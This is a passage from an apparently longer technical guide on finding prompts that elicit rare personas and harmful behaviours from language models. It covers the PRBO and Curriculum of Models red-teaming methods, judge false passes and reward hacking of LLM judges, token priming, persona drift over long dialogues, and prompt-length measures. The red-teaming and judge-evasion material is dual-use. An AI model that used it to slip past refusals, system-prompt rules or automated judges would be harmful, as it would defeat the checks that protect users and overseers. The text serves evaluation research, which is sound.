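A rare behaviour may also be easy to elicit once the right prompts are known. There may be thousands of good prompts that the investigator seldom writes because they are unlike anything in its training. A search can therefore have zero successes because the behaviour is hard to elicit from the target, because the investigator seldom writes the prompts that work, or both.

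### The propensity bound

*Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), from the non-profit research lab Transluce, proposes a remedy called the propensity bound (PRBO). It replaces the missing successes with responses from a second model that shows the behaviour more readily. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann calls this second model the proposal model and says it provides a smoother reward.

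The starting point is the target's propensity under a prompt, which is the expected score *J(x)* again, but without a separate set of questions:

*P(x)* = Σ *p(y | x)* · *s(y)*, summed over every possible response *y*

Here *s(y)* is a score between 0 and 1. If good responses are rare, sampling from the target will almost always give an estimate of zero. Importance weighting avoids this by sampling from the proposal model instead and correcting for the difference. Write *q(y | x)* for the probability that the proposal model gives response *y*. Multiplying and dividing by *q* doesn't change the sum, as long as the proposal model can produce every response that scores above zero:

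*P(x)* = Σ *q(y | x)* · (*p(y | x)* / *q(y | x)*) · *s(y)* = E[(*p(y | x)* / *q(y | x)*) · *s(y)*], with *y* drawn from *q*

Suppose the proposal model flatters the user in half of its responses, and the target is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those responses. If a flattering response scores 1 and any other scores 0, each flattering response counts for 1/5,000 after weighting and the others count for 0. The average is 1/10,000, so the target would flatter the user once in 10,000 responses. A handful of samples from the proposal model is enough to work this out, whereas sampling from the target would take about 10,000 responses to produce one example.

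Real responses are long, and the ratio of their probabilities can vary by many orders of magnitude. One unusual sample can then dominate the average. Taking logarithms makes the estimate much steadier. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log *P(x)* ≥ E[log *s(y)* + log *p(y | x)* − log *q(y | x)*], with *y* drawn from *q*

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log-propensity and can serve as the investigator's reward. It is high when the proposal model's responses show the behaviour and the target is almost as likely to produce them as the proposal model is. A score of zero would make the bound minus infinity, so a program needs to set a small minimum score above zero.

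The bound can distinguish between two prompts that would both probably score zero in any realistic sample. For example, a target model might flatter once in 10,000 responses to the first prompt and once in a million to the second, while the proposal model always flatters. In natural logarithms, the target's propensities are −9.2 and −13.8. If the bound is tight, the investigator receives a clearly better reward for the first prompt.

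The tightness of the bound depends on the proposal model. The gap equals the KL divergence between the proposal model's responses and the target's responses when it shows the behaviour, weighted by their scores. A proposal model that flatters people in teenage slang would give a very low bound for a target that flatters them like a banker, even if the target did so often. A low bound is therefore no evidence that a character is unreachable, but a high one is good evidence that the target would show it, provided that the judge's scores are right.

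The calculation needs the target's probabilities for responses that another model wrote. Transluce used PRBO on the open-weight models Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce* page, the investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

The prompts seemed ordinary, which matters for reachability because a user might write one. But Schwettmann notes that these methods find situations in which a behaviour can occur but don't show how likely those situations are in real use. Transluce is working on simulated users to estimate that likelihood.

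*WeirdChat*, a later catalogue from Transluce (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), lists more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour found in six open-weight models. Some are what one might expect from a different character, such as denying being an AI or claiming to have a body. One search method evolved prompts using access to the model's internals, and another generated and tested prompts in bulk. Each prompt is a single user message.

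Chowdhury and colleagues then sampled many more responses to estimate how often each pattern occurs. Some appeared in 1% of responses and others consistently. A search that takes one response per prompt would miss a 1% behaviour 99 times out of 100, even with the right prompt. A failed query therefore doesn't show whether the prompt was wrong or the behaviour just didn't appear in that response.

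### Training against progressively harder targets

Burzyński and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, Curriculum of Models (CoM). The investigator first trains against a version of the target that shows the behaviour easily, then against harder versions until it reaches the original. They use it for harmful requests, so the easiest version rarely refuses.

To make that version, they fine-tune the target on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They use LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights *W*₀ alone and learns an update Δ*W* to add to them. Scaling the update gives the versions in between:

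*W*(α) = *W*₀ + α · Δ*W*

At α = 1, the update has its full effect and the model rarely refuses. At α = 0, the model is the original target. Refusals increase smoothly as α falls, so the steps can be small enough for the investigator to adapt. When a group's mean score reaches a threshold, the program moves to the next lower value of α. In a typical run, the reward drops after each reduction and then recovers. The investigator trains against modified models, but the final test uses only the original.

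The investigator was Qwen3.5-9B, and the judge was GPT-OSS-120B. The targets were Gemma 4 31B, with and without written reasoning before its answers, and GPT-OSS-120B itself. Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate investigator for each of four behaviours on each target, 12 settings in total, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They compared CoM with PRBO and with direct training against the original target. The table shows the range of success rates over the four behaviours, each averaged over three seeds. A success is a single response with a perfect score on a strict rubric.

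| Target | Direct training | PRBO | CoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 0% | 0–10% | below 1% to 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | below 1% to 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0–16% | about 0% | 26–61% |

CoM had the highest mean in all 12 settings, while direct training scored zero in 11. CoM's lead was sometimes tiny. In three of the Gemma settings, it succeeded about 1% of the time or less, and some of its runs never succeeded.

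The choice of behaviours partly explains the zeros. Burzyński and colleagues deliberately picked behaviours that a lightly trained investigator had failed to elicit from the original target in thousands of attempts, but that a weakened version of that target showed readily. This is a sensible way to test a remedy for sparse rewards, but it doesn't show how often direct training fails in general.

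The same selection makes the results useful for judging what a failed search means. Thousands of attempts had produced nothing from GPT-OSS-120B on these four behaviours. After the investigator's CoM training, between a quarter and three-fifths of single attempts succeeded, with GPT-OSS-120B's weights unchanged. Thousands of failures therefore don't rule out that a better-trained investigator could elicit a behaviour in more than half of its attempts. The results are about compliance with harmful requests, but the argument doesn't depend on that and should hold for a character too.

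### Why PRBO failed on one behaviour and won on many

PRBO's poor results surprised Burzyński and colleagues. A common cause was that the investigator kept refusing to write the prompts, and the target's resistance played little part. They examined one behaviour of GPT-OSS-120B on which PRBO had failed with all three seeds. Fine-tuning the investigator beforehand stopped its refusals, but only one of three runs then produced any successes. Increasing the group from 64 prompts to 256 didn't help.

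CoM did not need this preparatory fine-tuning. Early in the curriculum, almost any direct request gets an answer, so an investigator is likely to earn a reward as soon as it stops refusing. That may explain much of CoM's advantage when there is only one behaviour to learn from. The direct-training baseline did receive the fine-tuning, because without it the investigator often refused and learned nothing.

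With several behaviours trained together, the order changed. Burzyński and colleagues trained one investigator on eight behaviours and tested it on 39 others that it had not seen. These are the average success rates on the 39:

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | CoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

PRBO led on both targets, and on GPT-OSS-120B even direct training did slightly better than CoM. Burzyński and colleagues think that a varied set of behaviours provides a natural curriculum, since an investigator can learn on the easy ones and apply the skill to the hard ones. But the earlier experiment used only behaviours chosen for being hard, so the sets differ in difficulty as well as number, and we can't tell from the two tables how much of PRBO's recovery came from training on several behaviours at once.

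As with gradient search, a single run can be misleading. The three direct-training runs on Gemma averaged 7.0% success, but two had almost none, so the third must have succeeded about 21% of the time.

PRBO could give better or worse results in this comparison with another proposal model, because the quality of the bound depends on that choice. Burzyński and colleagues used their refusal-weakened target as the proposal model, while Transluce's earlier work on the same set of tasks used a different one.

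### Choosing a method for a character

Ordinary reinforcement learning with a judge may be enough for a character that the target adopts fairly often, in which case neither remedy is worth the effort. For a rare character, it makes sense to train on several characters of varying difficulty, including some easy ones. A researcher who wants the sycophantic adviser might add a merely encouraging friend and a flattering salesman. Burzyński and colleagues' results on harmful requests suggest that this could help more than the choice between PRBO and CoM, although they did not test characters.

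Like the objective based on a reference, both remedies need a model that already shows the character. For harmful requests, one fine-tuned model that rarely refuses can be used for many behaviours. But even a model that never refuses wouldn't be a sycophantic adviser, so the researcher would have to fine-tune the target on examples of sycophantic advice. Those examples are easy to write, but a character that nobody has seen may be harder to write examples for.

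Testing each prompt on 20 questions would also increase the number of queries in a 64-prompt training step from 64 to 1,280. The researcher could use fewer questions early in training and add the rest later, but this risks rewarding prompts that work on only a few subjects.

A curriculum can be informative even if it never reaches the original target. Suppose the investigator elicits the adviser when the update has 30% of its full strength, but fails at 20%. This shows roughly how far the target had to move toward the character before this search could find it, which is more useful than a score of zero. But the threshold depends on the fine-tuning examples and the investigator's skill, so comparing two characters would require several investigators and more than one set of examples for each character.

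## Checking that the prompt found the character

A prompt can pass the search's score threshold even if the target model hasn't taken on the character at all. The score reflects only how the judge, or another scoring method, rated some responses to some questions. Five checks catch most of these false successes.

### New questions and fresh responses

The researcher should first run the winning prompt on questions that the search never used. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) show that the choice of question matters more for some traits than for others. Their personality test, TRAIT, has 8,000 multiple-choice questions and places each description of a trait in five everyday situations. For agreeableness, the eight models they tested split their answers three to two in 51.9% of these sets. For narcissism, the models gave the same kind of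 answer in all five situations 61.2% of the time. Some characters therefore need many more test questions than others.

Fresh responses also expose prompts that passed only because the judge made a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of the responses that don't show the character, and a search takes one response from each of 500 prompts, none of which works. The probability that at least one response passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A search that stops at the first pass would stop after about 100 attempts on average, and the researcher would record that eliciting the character took about 100 queries, even though none of the prompts elicited it.

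Some prompts usually do work, so the general case mixes real and false successes. Write π for the share of attempts that really show the character, η for the share of those that the judge passes, and φ for the share of failures that it wrongly passes. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to get the share of passes that are genuine:

*genuine share* = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

The denominator is the probability that an attempt passes, so a search takes 1 / (πη + (1 − π)φ) attempts on average to get its first pass. The table assumes a fairly good judge, with η = 0.9 and φ = 0.01.

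| Attempts that really succeed | Average attempts until a real success | Average attempts until the judge passes one | Passes that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 53 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 92 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.9% |

The character in the last row is a thousand times harder to reach than the one in the first, but the search makes it look only ten times harder. With this judge, no character can appear to take more than 100 attempts on average. For characters that really take more, the count measures the judge's error rate, and it underestimates difficulty most for the hardest ones.

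If the judge's mistakes are random, retesting rules out most prompts that passed by mistake. A prompt that never works has less than a 2% chance of getting two or more passes in 20 fresh responses.

### A different judge and a human reader

Retesting with the same judge doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. *Agentic Security* describes a testing program that reported many successful attacks on a model. Most of these were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase, and the program counted them because it checked only for the phrase. The paper estimates that simple pattern matchers like this pass about 90% of real successes and 30% of failures. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, only about 3% of the passes are real successes.

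Language-model judges have blind spots too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested them on replies with no content, such as a single colon. GPT-4o accepted such replies as correct up to 35% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were also susceptible. Researchers call it reward hacking when a search exploits such blind spots, and Li and colleagues report some instances in their experiments with investigators. When they rewarded an investigator for making the target begin its response with an agreeable sentence, they added a judge to check that the rest complied.

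A second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to harmful requests, from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. People had labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already passed, so the sample included few obvious refusals, which are easy to classify. The judges might do better on unfiltered responses, but a researcher checking a winning prompt also has a filtered sample, because the first judge has already passed that prompt's responses.

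The paper also found that much of the apparent success of Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request, came from false passes. For *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people regraded 400 responses that StrongREJECT had passed. False passes often affected repeated sampling less than they affected single attempts, because most runs contained several harmful responses. The two findings are compatible because false passes matter little when real successes are common, as in the first row of the table, but dominate when real successes are rare. In both cases, requiring several passing responses is safer than accepting one.

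A person should therefore read a random sample of the responses that passed. If 5% of the passes were false, a random sample of 60 would contain no false passes only about 5% of the time, so finding none in 60 is fairly strong evidence that the rate is below 5%.

Agreement between people and judges on harm or refusals is a poor guide to their agreement on character. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), one of the researchers and a judge rated the same 250 items. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.96 on whether a response was a refusal, but only 0.44 on which of two responses better answered a question while staying in character.

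### A plain request

The winning prompt also needs two baselines, a plain request to play the character and no added prompt. Without them, the length of a search can mislead in either direction. If a plain request works at once, a search that took 5,000 queries makes the character look much harder to reach than it is. If the default assistant already shows the trait, almost any prompt will pass and the character will look very easy to reach. Saini and colleagues tested models that were already sycophantic about 80% of the time. On those models, a search for sycophancy with a threshold of 75% could "succeed" with its first random string.

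Plain requests work for many traits but not all. Lee and colleagues told models they were assistants with a high or low level of a trait. On the TRAIT personality test, scores moved in the requested direction in 77.5% of cases for the five standard personality traits and 83.3% for three darker ones, such as narcissism. But their prompts were not very effective at eliciting high psychopathy or low conscientiousness. If few prompts really elicit traits like these, a search is more likely to return one that only appears to work.

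Comparing the search with a plain request is fair only if the plain request gets as many attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this point by analogy with medicine, where nobody would compare three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Published success rates often differ in a similar way, because some count a single response and others count the best of many. Li and colleagues, for example, reported an 80.7% success rate on traits from the psychiatric manual, but they allowed 25 attempts per trait. With 25 attempts, a plain request that brought out each trait only 10% of the time would score 93%.

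### Copied words and inserted letters

A prompt can pass all these checks by supplying the words that the judge rewards. Li and colleagues' investigators wrote such prompts, telling the target to repeat an exact string or to rewrite a passage in the character's voice. Instructions to repeat a string exploit language models' tendency to continue repetitions.

A request to rewrite a passage takes one query whether the passage comes from a sycophant or a lighthouse keeper, so the number of queries doesn't measure how reachable either character is. To test whether a prompt only elicits rewriting, a researcher can keep the instruction and replace the passage with one from the opposite character. If the target model rewrites a blunt adviser's words just as readily, the prompt elicits rewriting, not sycophancy. The researcher can also ask a question that the passage doesn't answer. Unlike a script,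 a description of the character still requires the target to work out what such a person would say about something new.

Reading the prompts next to the rubric catches other mistakes. Li and colleagues' table of examples lists the target trait as persistent skin-picking, but all the prompts are about someone who can't part with possessions. The label is probably a slip, but nobody could have detected it from the success rates.

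In multiple-choice tests, a prompt may succeed just by getting the model to copy a single letter. In the sycophancy questions that Saini and colleagues used, the sycophantic answer was often labelled "(A)". Some of the prompts their RESGA search found, including one that ended in "al al b", contained the letter of the other answer. A "b" in the prompt makes "B" a more probable answer, whatever the question is about. Saini and colleagues call this token priming and attribute it to induction heads, parts of a model that continue a text by copying patterns from earlier in it. They note it mainly in RESGA's prompts, but an SAEGA prompt they print for the preference for short-term gains also contains a lone "B".

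Saini and colleagues scored their prompts on questions held out from the search, but this probably would not have revealed the trick, because questions from the same benchmark are likely to have the same imbalance in their labels. Swapping the labels on half the questions would expose it. Suppose a model gives the sycophantic answer 60% of the time, and a prompt adds 30 percentage points to whichever answer is labelled B. The rate of sycophantic answers falls to 30% when they are labelled A, which looks like a large reduction in sycophancy, but rises to 90% when they are labelled B. The average is still 60%, so the prompt has not made the model less sycophantic.

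Lee and colleagues found that, even without an optimised prompt, swapping the order of the answer options changed about a third of the models' answers to questions about the five standard personality traits.

SAEGA's effect on sycophancy looks less like a trick. Its prompts made words such as "Yes" and "Agree" less probable and words such as "However" and "But" more probable. Saini and colleagues interpret this as a shift toward critical evaluation, but a response can open with "However" and still endorse the user's plan.

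### Other seeds and longer conversations

A random seed determines which tokens a program picks when it samples from a model, so the researcher should repeat the test with several seeds. When training on rubrics, Li and colleagues instead always took the target's most probable token, which gives one fixed response per prompt. That response may show the character even if most sampled responses wouldn't, in which case the test overstates the prompt's reliability.

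The search also needs repeating, since one quick success may be luck. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a search takes 100 attempts on average. But if a researcher runs ten searches and reports only the fastest, the reported number will average about ten.

A prompt that works reliably on single questions may not keep the model in character through a conversation. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested this in December 2025 on seven models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to Google's commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used plain system prompts to assign eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. They ran each character through two kinds of dialogue, each about 102 rounds long. One was an interview about the character's life and opinions, and the other consisted of ordinary requests, such as recipes and travel plans. They also tested each model without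 a character and ran every dialogue with two orderings of the questions, which made 36 dialogues per model.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each 100-round dialogue at ten evenly spaced points and asked the test questions after each cut, because holding a new conversation for every question would have taken too many queries. For one prompt and 20 test questions, this method takes about 300 queries, compared with more than 10,000 if every question at every point needed its own conversation.

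The model got worse at playing its characters both in interviews and when handling ordinary requests, but the decline came much sooner with ordinary requests. There, the ratings for knowledge, style and staying in character were significantly worse than at the start by round 7 and never recovered. In interviews, they were significantly worse only in the final rounds. Answers to questions about the character's own background and expertise got worse in both kinds of dialogue.

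The models mostly went back to their default. Their personality scores moved toward those of the version without a character, and they refused more of the unsafe requests. By the end of the dialogues, a program found 41% fewer word patterns distinguishing the two versions. Larger models held their characters better, though the decline was still significant in the largest. The dialogues fit within every model's context window, so the models had not lost the instruction.

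These dialogues were longer than 99.99% of WildChat conversations, so the results for the final rounds are weak evidence about ordinary use. Seven rounds is much more realistic. All eight characters were well-known and fictional, and the prompts named them, so prompts found by a search could behave differently. Some would probably do worse in later turns, since most of the suffixes that Ho and colleagues optimised for one turn failed on Llama in the next. If a search scores only first responses, prompts that fail later still count as successes, and the measured cost is that of producing a brief impression of the character.

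Conversation can also push a model away from its default, as it did in Lu and colleagues' simulated therapy sessions. The researcher should therefore run the same conversation without the prompt that the search selected. If the character still appears, the researcher shouldn't attribute it to a short prompt, because the conversation produced it.

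## Prompt length as a measure

Once a prompt has passed these checks, a researcher can count its tokens. Length is the easiest measure to collect and explain. Intuitively, a rarer character should need a longer prompt. A mathematical argument supports this, but real models only partly satisfy its assumptions.

### The mixture argument

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* treats a model as a mixture of sources of text. One source is the character, and the rest is everything else the model might write. Write *a* for the character's weight before any prompt, and *p*_char*(x)* and *p*_rest*(x)* for the probabilities that the two parts give to a text *x*:

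*p(x)* = *a* · *p*_char*(x)* + (1 − *a*) · *p*_rest*(x)*

A prompt leaves the two parts as they are but changes their weights, by Bayes' rule:

*odds of the character after x* = (*a* / (1 − *a*)) · (*p*_char*(x)* / *p*_rest*(x)*)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the evidence from each token can be added. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the word "foghorn" is 148 times as common in the gloomy lighthouse keeper's text as elsewhere, it adds 5 nats, while a word that is only 1.65 times as common adds 0.5.

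Suppose the lighthouse keeper has a weight of one in a million. The log-odds then start at −13.8, so the prompt must supply 13.8 nats to reach even odds. That takes 28 tokens at 0.5 nats each, or 3 tokens at 5 nats each. In general, if a token supplies *g* nats on average, the length needed is

*n* ≈ (1/*g*) · log(1/*a*)

At even odds, the character would appear in only half the responses. Reaching 99% takes another 4.6 nats, for a total of 37 tokens at the lower rate or 4 at the higher one.

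Because of the logarithm, even very rare characters need only slightly longer prompts. A character a thousand times rarer than the lighthouse keeper needs 6.9 more nats, or 14 more tokens at the lower rate and 2 at the higher. This could explain why short prompts can elicit behaviour that a model almost never shows unprompted.

Prompt length ranks characters by weight only if each token supplies the same amount of evidence for every character. Tokens supply more evidence for distinctive characters, so a single length can't separate rarity from distinctiveness. Suppose the sycophantic adviser has a weight of one in a hundred but talks so much like the default assistant that each token supplies only 0.25 nats. The adviser then needs 19 tokens, while the lighthouse keeper needs 3 at the higher rate despite being ten thousand times rarer.

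### Testing the assumptions

The paper's theorem measures prompt length in sentences rather than tokens. It guarantees that a prompt of (1/β)(log 1/*a* + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences exists, where β is the minimum average evidence per sentence and ε is how far the model's behaviour score may remain from the limit set for the character. With *a* = 10⁻⁶, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is four sentences. The proof builds the prompt from text that the character itself would write. A plain request or a string of gibberish might be shorter, so the theorem gives only an upper bound on the shortest prompt's length.

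Treating the model as a mixture requires very little, because anyone can in principle divide its training text into two groups. The theorem's other assumptions are more demanding. The character's part of the mixture must stay in character whatever text comes before it, and each further sentence must keep adding evidence.

Prompts get much longer if each addition supplies less evidence than the last. The paper shows that the argument still works when the evidence per sentence shrinks slowly, as a power of the prompt's length. If the same idea applies to tokens, with the first supplying 0.5 nats and the *k*th supplying 0.5/√*k*, the prompt for the lighthouse keeper needs about 210 tokens to reach even odds instead of 28.

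Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that characters faded over long dialogues, even in interviews about the character's own life. This also fits the simple account poorly, because on that account every reply in character should be further evidence for the character and make it more stable.

The paper tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, with disagreeableness as the unwanted behaviour. Nobody can extract a model's components, so the experimenters used a copy of the model fine-tuned on disagreeable statements to stand in for the character. They sampled prompts from the copy and gave them to the chat model. After about three sentences, the chat model's predictions were close to the copy's and its statements were disagreeable. From the curves, the paper estimates log(1/*a*) at 18 to 30 nats and the evidence at 5 to 20 nats per sentence, across this behaviour and one other. These ranges correspond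 to prompts of about one to six sentences.

The result also depended on formatting. The experimenters made two kinds of fine-tuned copy, one with line breaks between the statements and one with the markers of a user's turn between them. With prompts from the line-break copy, the chat model's predictions stayed about 20 nats per sentence away from the copy's. Only prompts from the user-turn copy changed the chat model's behaviour. The evidence a sentence supplies therefore depends on its format as well as on the character.

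The first copy is also hard to reconcile with the theory. In a true mixture, *p(x)* is never less than *a* · *p*_char*(x)*, so the total divergence can't exceed log(1/*a*), however long the text. A gap of 20 nats per sentence over five sentences would require a weight *a* of at most e⁻¹⁰⁰. That copy was probably not a component of the chat model in any useful sense, and the paper acknowledges that its copies are only stand-ins.

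The paper conjectures that post-training might make an unwanted behaviour rarer but also more distinct. The estimated evidence per sentence was about a fifth as large for the model before post-training. If the conjecture is right, the two changes could cancel out, and a developer could make a character much rarer without lengthening the shortest prompt that elicits it. For example, a character with a weight of one in a hundred and 1 nat per token needs five tokens, and so does a character that is a hundred million times rarer, with a weight of one in ten billion, but has 5 nats per token.

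The required length also depends on the surrounding text. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour is evidence for the default, and under the theory, offsetting each of its sentences can take more than one sentence. In the experiment, a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Prompt lengths are therefore comparable only between searches that used the same system prompt and question template.

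### What ten tokens can reach

Searches can test the link between rarity and length directly, at least for single tokens. Bhargava and colleagues looked for short prompts that would make a chosen token the most likely continuation of a Wikipedia passage. They call a model *k*-ε controllable on a set of passages and target tokens if

Pr(no prompt of at most *k* tokens produces the target) ≤ ε

The reachable share is at least 1 − ε. With prompts of at most ten tokens, the search reached the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time on all three models. For tokens chosen at random from the vocabulary, it succeeded on 46.42% of 616 pairs with Falcon-7b, so ε for random tokens was at most about 0.54.

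These experiments also measured each target's base loss, its negative log-probability before the prompt, which plays the role of log(1/*a*). Base loss predicted the required prompt length poorly, so a token count would have been a bad estimate of rarity even in this simple setting. Length would have risen in proportion to base loss if the evidence per token were constant. Targets with a very low loss never needed long prompts, as the mixture argument would suggest, but the lengths required for other targets varied widely. For random targets, the required length was nearly unrelated to how high the model had originally ranked the token.

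The search may have missed some prompts. At each length from four tokens up, it used 34 steps of GCG with 768 candidates per step, or about 26,000 in total. More steps might have reached some of the other 54% of random targets. Using the same number of steps at every length could also make longer prompts look less useful than they are, because they have more tokens to optimise.

A proof that no prompt of a given length works would avoid this problem. Bhargava and colleagues give such a proof for a single self-attention layer, the part of a model where tokens exchange information. If the layer's output without the prompt is too far from the desired output, no prompt of *k* tokens can correct it. The distance a prompt can correct grows in proportion to *k*. But the proof does not cover a whole model, which stacks many such layers with other operations between them.

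The definition is easy to adapt to characters by replacing the target tokens with a set of characters and reporting the share that reach the success threshold with a prompt of at most *k* tokens. In the single-token experiments, the unreached share fell by a roughly constant factor with each added prompt token. The curve for characters might have a different shape, since a prompt has to elicit the character across many questions.

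### Why counting strings says little about characters

The number of possible short prompts also limits what they can produce. If a program always picks the model's most probable token, each prompt produces exactly one output. With a vocabulary of 128,000, eight-token prompts can produce at most 128,000⁸ different outputs. There are 128,000⁹ strings of nine tokens, so at most one in 128,000 of them can be the output of an eight-token prompt.

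Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend this limit to soft prompts. A soft prompt consists of vectors that a program can adjust freely, so they need not match any real token. There would be infinitely many of them if the model could distinguish every tiny difference. But its arithmetic has finite precision. If each vector has *d* numbers, lies within a radius *r* and changes the output only when it moves by about ε, then *m* vectors can produce at most

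(1 + 2*r*/ε)^(*dm*)

different outputs. The number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length, so the length up to which most strings are accessible can grow only in proportion to *m*. Beyond it, the accessible share falls exponentially.

Meyer and colleagues tested this on small open models with one to five learned vectors and 20 target strings at each length. The models reproduced nearly all strings up to a threshold length and very few beyond it. The threshold grew almost linearly with the number of vectors, though the simplest version of the bound was 8 to 20 times too high. The models could reproduce longer strings when the text came from books than when it was random, probably because a model can predict part of ordinary text without the vectors.

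This limit barely constrains characters, because it applies to one exact string and many different responses can show the same character. Choosing one of Lu and colleagues' 275 roles takes about 8 bits of information, and a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry 17, so counting can't rule out that every role has a one-token prompt. Sampling weakens the limit further. Meyer and colleagues point out that an inaccessible string can never have a probability above 50% under sampling, but no individual response from the sycophantic adviser needs a probability close to that.

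### Famous names and written-in characters

A famous name can bring out in one or two tokens a character that would otherwise take a paragraph to describe. "HAL 9000" evokes a calm voice, a red camera eye and a willingness to refuse orders. A newly invented ship's computer with an equally distinctive manner would have to be described in full. The difference in prompt length would mostly reflect how often each character appears in the training data.

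Work on memorised text shows how much repetition can shorten a prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, searched for the shortest prompt that makes a model reproduce a given string exactly. On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, the search found prompts shorter than the text itself for almost half of a set of famous quotations, but for none of the sentences from news articles published after the model's training. They didn't test names, but a name that appears thousands of times next to a character's lines probably works in a similar way.

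Whether the prompt should be allowed to include the character's name depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how easily a user could elicit the character should allow names, since users know them too. Someone comparing how far two characters are from the default assistant should forbid names, or search both with and without them.

Long prompts raise the opposite problem, because they can specify the character instead of eliciting it. If a 300-token prompt describes how the sycophantic adviser discusses investments, quarrels, job offers and diets, with a sample sentence for each, its length mainly measures how much of the character the researcher supplied.

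A short prompt is more informative because it cannot contain all this. If an eight-token prompt has passed the earlier checks and produces consistent flattery about restaurants, quarrels and diets, most of the adviser's behaviour must come from the model's weights.

### The adversarial compression ratio

Schwarzschild and colleagues had to deal with the same problem of supplied text, since a model that repeats a string on request need not have memorised it. Their solution is to compare the lengths of the output and the prompt. For a string *y*, the adversarial compression ratio is

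*ACR(y)* = |*y*| / |*x*\*|

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the string and *x*\* is the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. They call a string memorised if the ratio is above 1. A repeated string then doesn't count, because the prompt is longer than the output.

They also tested 100 strings of random tokens, and none had a prompt shorter than itself. This result was nearly certain in advance, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are only enough shorter prompts for about one string in 50,000. The failure to find shorter prompts for sentences from recent news is more informative. Those sentences were ordinary English, so the search could have found shorter prompts if the models were good at compressing English in general.

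The ratio can reveal material that a plain request doesn't. Schwarzschild and colleagues put an instruction not to give famous quotations in the system prompt of Llama-2-7B-chat, and the model refused to provide one. Adding a few optimised tokens after the request still made it reproduce a particular quotation, and this took nearly the same number of tokens as without the instruction. They also fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on facts about invented authors and then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. Prompt length might similarly show that a character is still easy to reach after a developer trains the model to refuse plain requests for it.

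The ratio itself can't be applied to characters, because a character has no fixed length. A three-token prompt can produce a thousand pages of pirate talk, which would give an enormous ratio. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave similar prompts, such as "count from 1 to 1000", out of scope. The output is far longer than the prompt, but the model computes it from a rule and need not have memorised it. A character is more like the counting rule than like a quotation.

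One could divide the length of the character's description by the length of the prompt instead. If a 60-token description of the adviser and an 8-token prompt work equally well, the ratio is 7.5. But a wordier description of the same character would raise the ratio, so it partly measures how concisely the researcher writes.

Control characters would be more useful, much as random strings and recent news were useful controls in the memorisation tests. A researcher could invent several characters by combining traits at random, describe each in the same number of words as the adviser, and run the same search on all of them. If the adviser needed 8 tokens and the invented characters about 40, the difference would be fairly good evidence that the model already represents something close to the adviser.

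### The shortest prompt found

The compression ratio is defined by the shortest prompt that exists, but a search returns only the shortest it finds. MiniPrompt, the search program used by Schwarzschild and colleagues, starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If the resulting prompt works, the program tries again with one token fewer. If not, it adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. The researchers acknowledge that the result is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt. With fewer steps, the program would stop testing short lengths sooner and return longer prompts for the same model.

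They repeated the experiment with a random search that uses no gradients. It did slightly worse, but the pattern across quotations, Wikipedia, news and random strings was the same. A researcher can check a ranking of characters in the same way. If several different searches produce the same ranking, it is less likely to be a quirk of one method, but all the searches might share a weakness, such as changing only one token at a time.

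Exhaustive testing can establish a lower bound on prompt length, but only for extremely short prompts. Bhargava and colleagues note that trying every single-token prompt takes one pass through the model per token in the vocabulary. Testing for a character at 100 queries per candidate would take 12.8 million queries for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which is a lot of computation but possible for a small model. If no token works, the shortest working prompt has at least two tokens. Testing every pair would take about 1.6 trillion queries.

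Most reported prompt lengths come with no useful lower bound on the shortest prompt that would work. If the shortest known prompt for one character has 12 tokens and for another has 20, the second may still have an undiscovered prompt of six. The gap is more convincing if a much larger search fails to reduce it.

### A character in one learned vector

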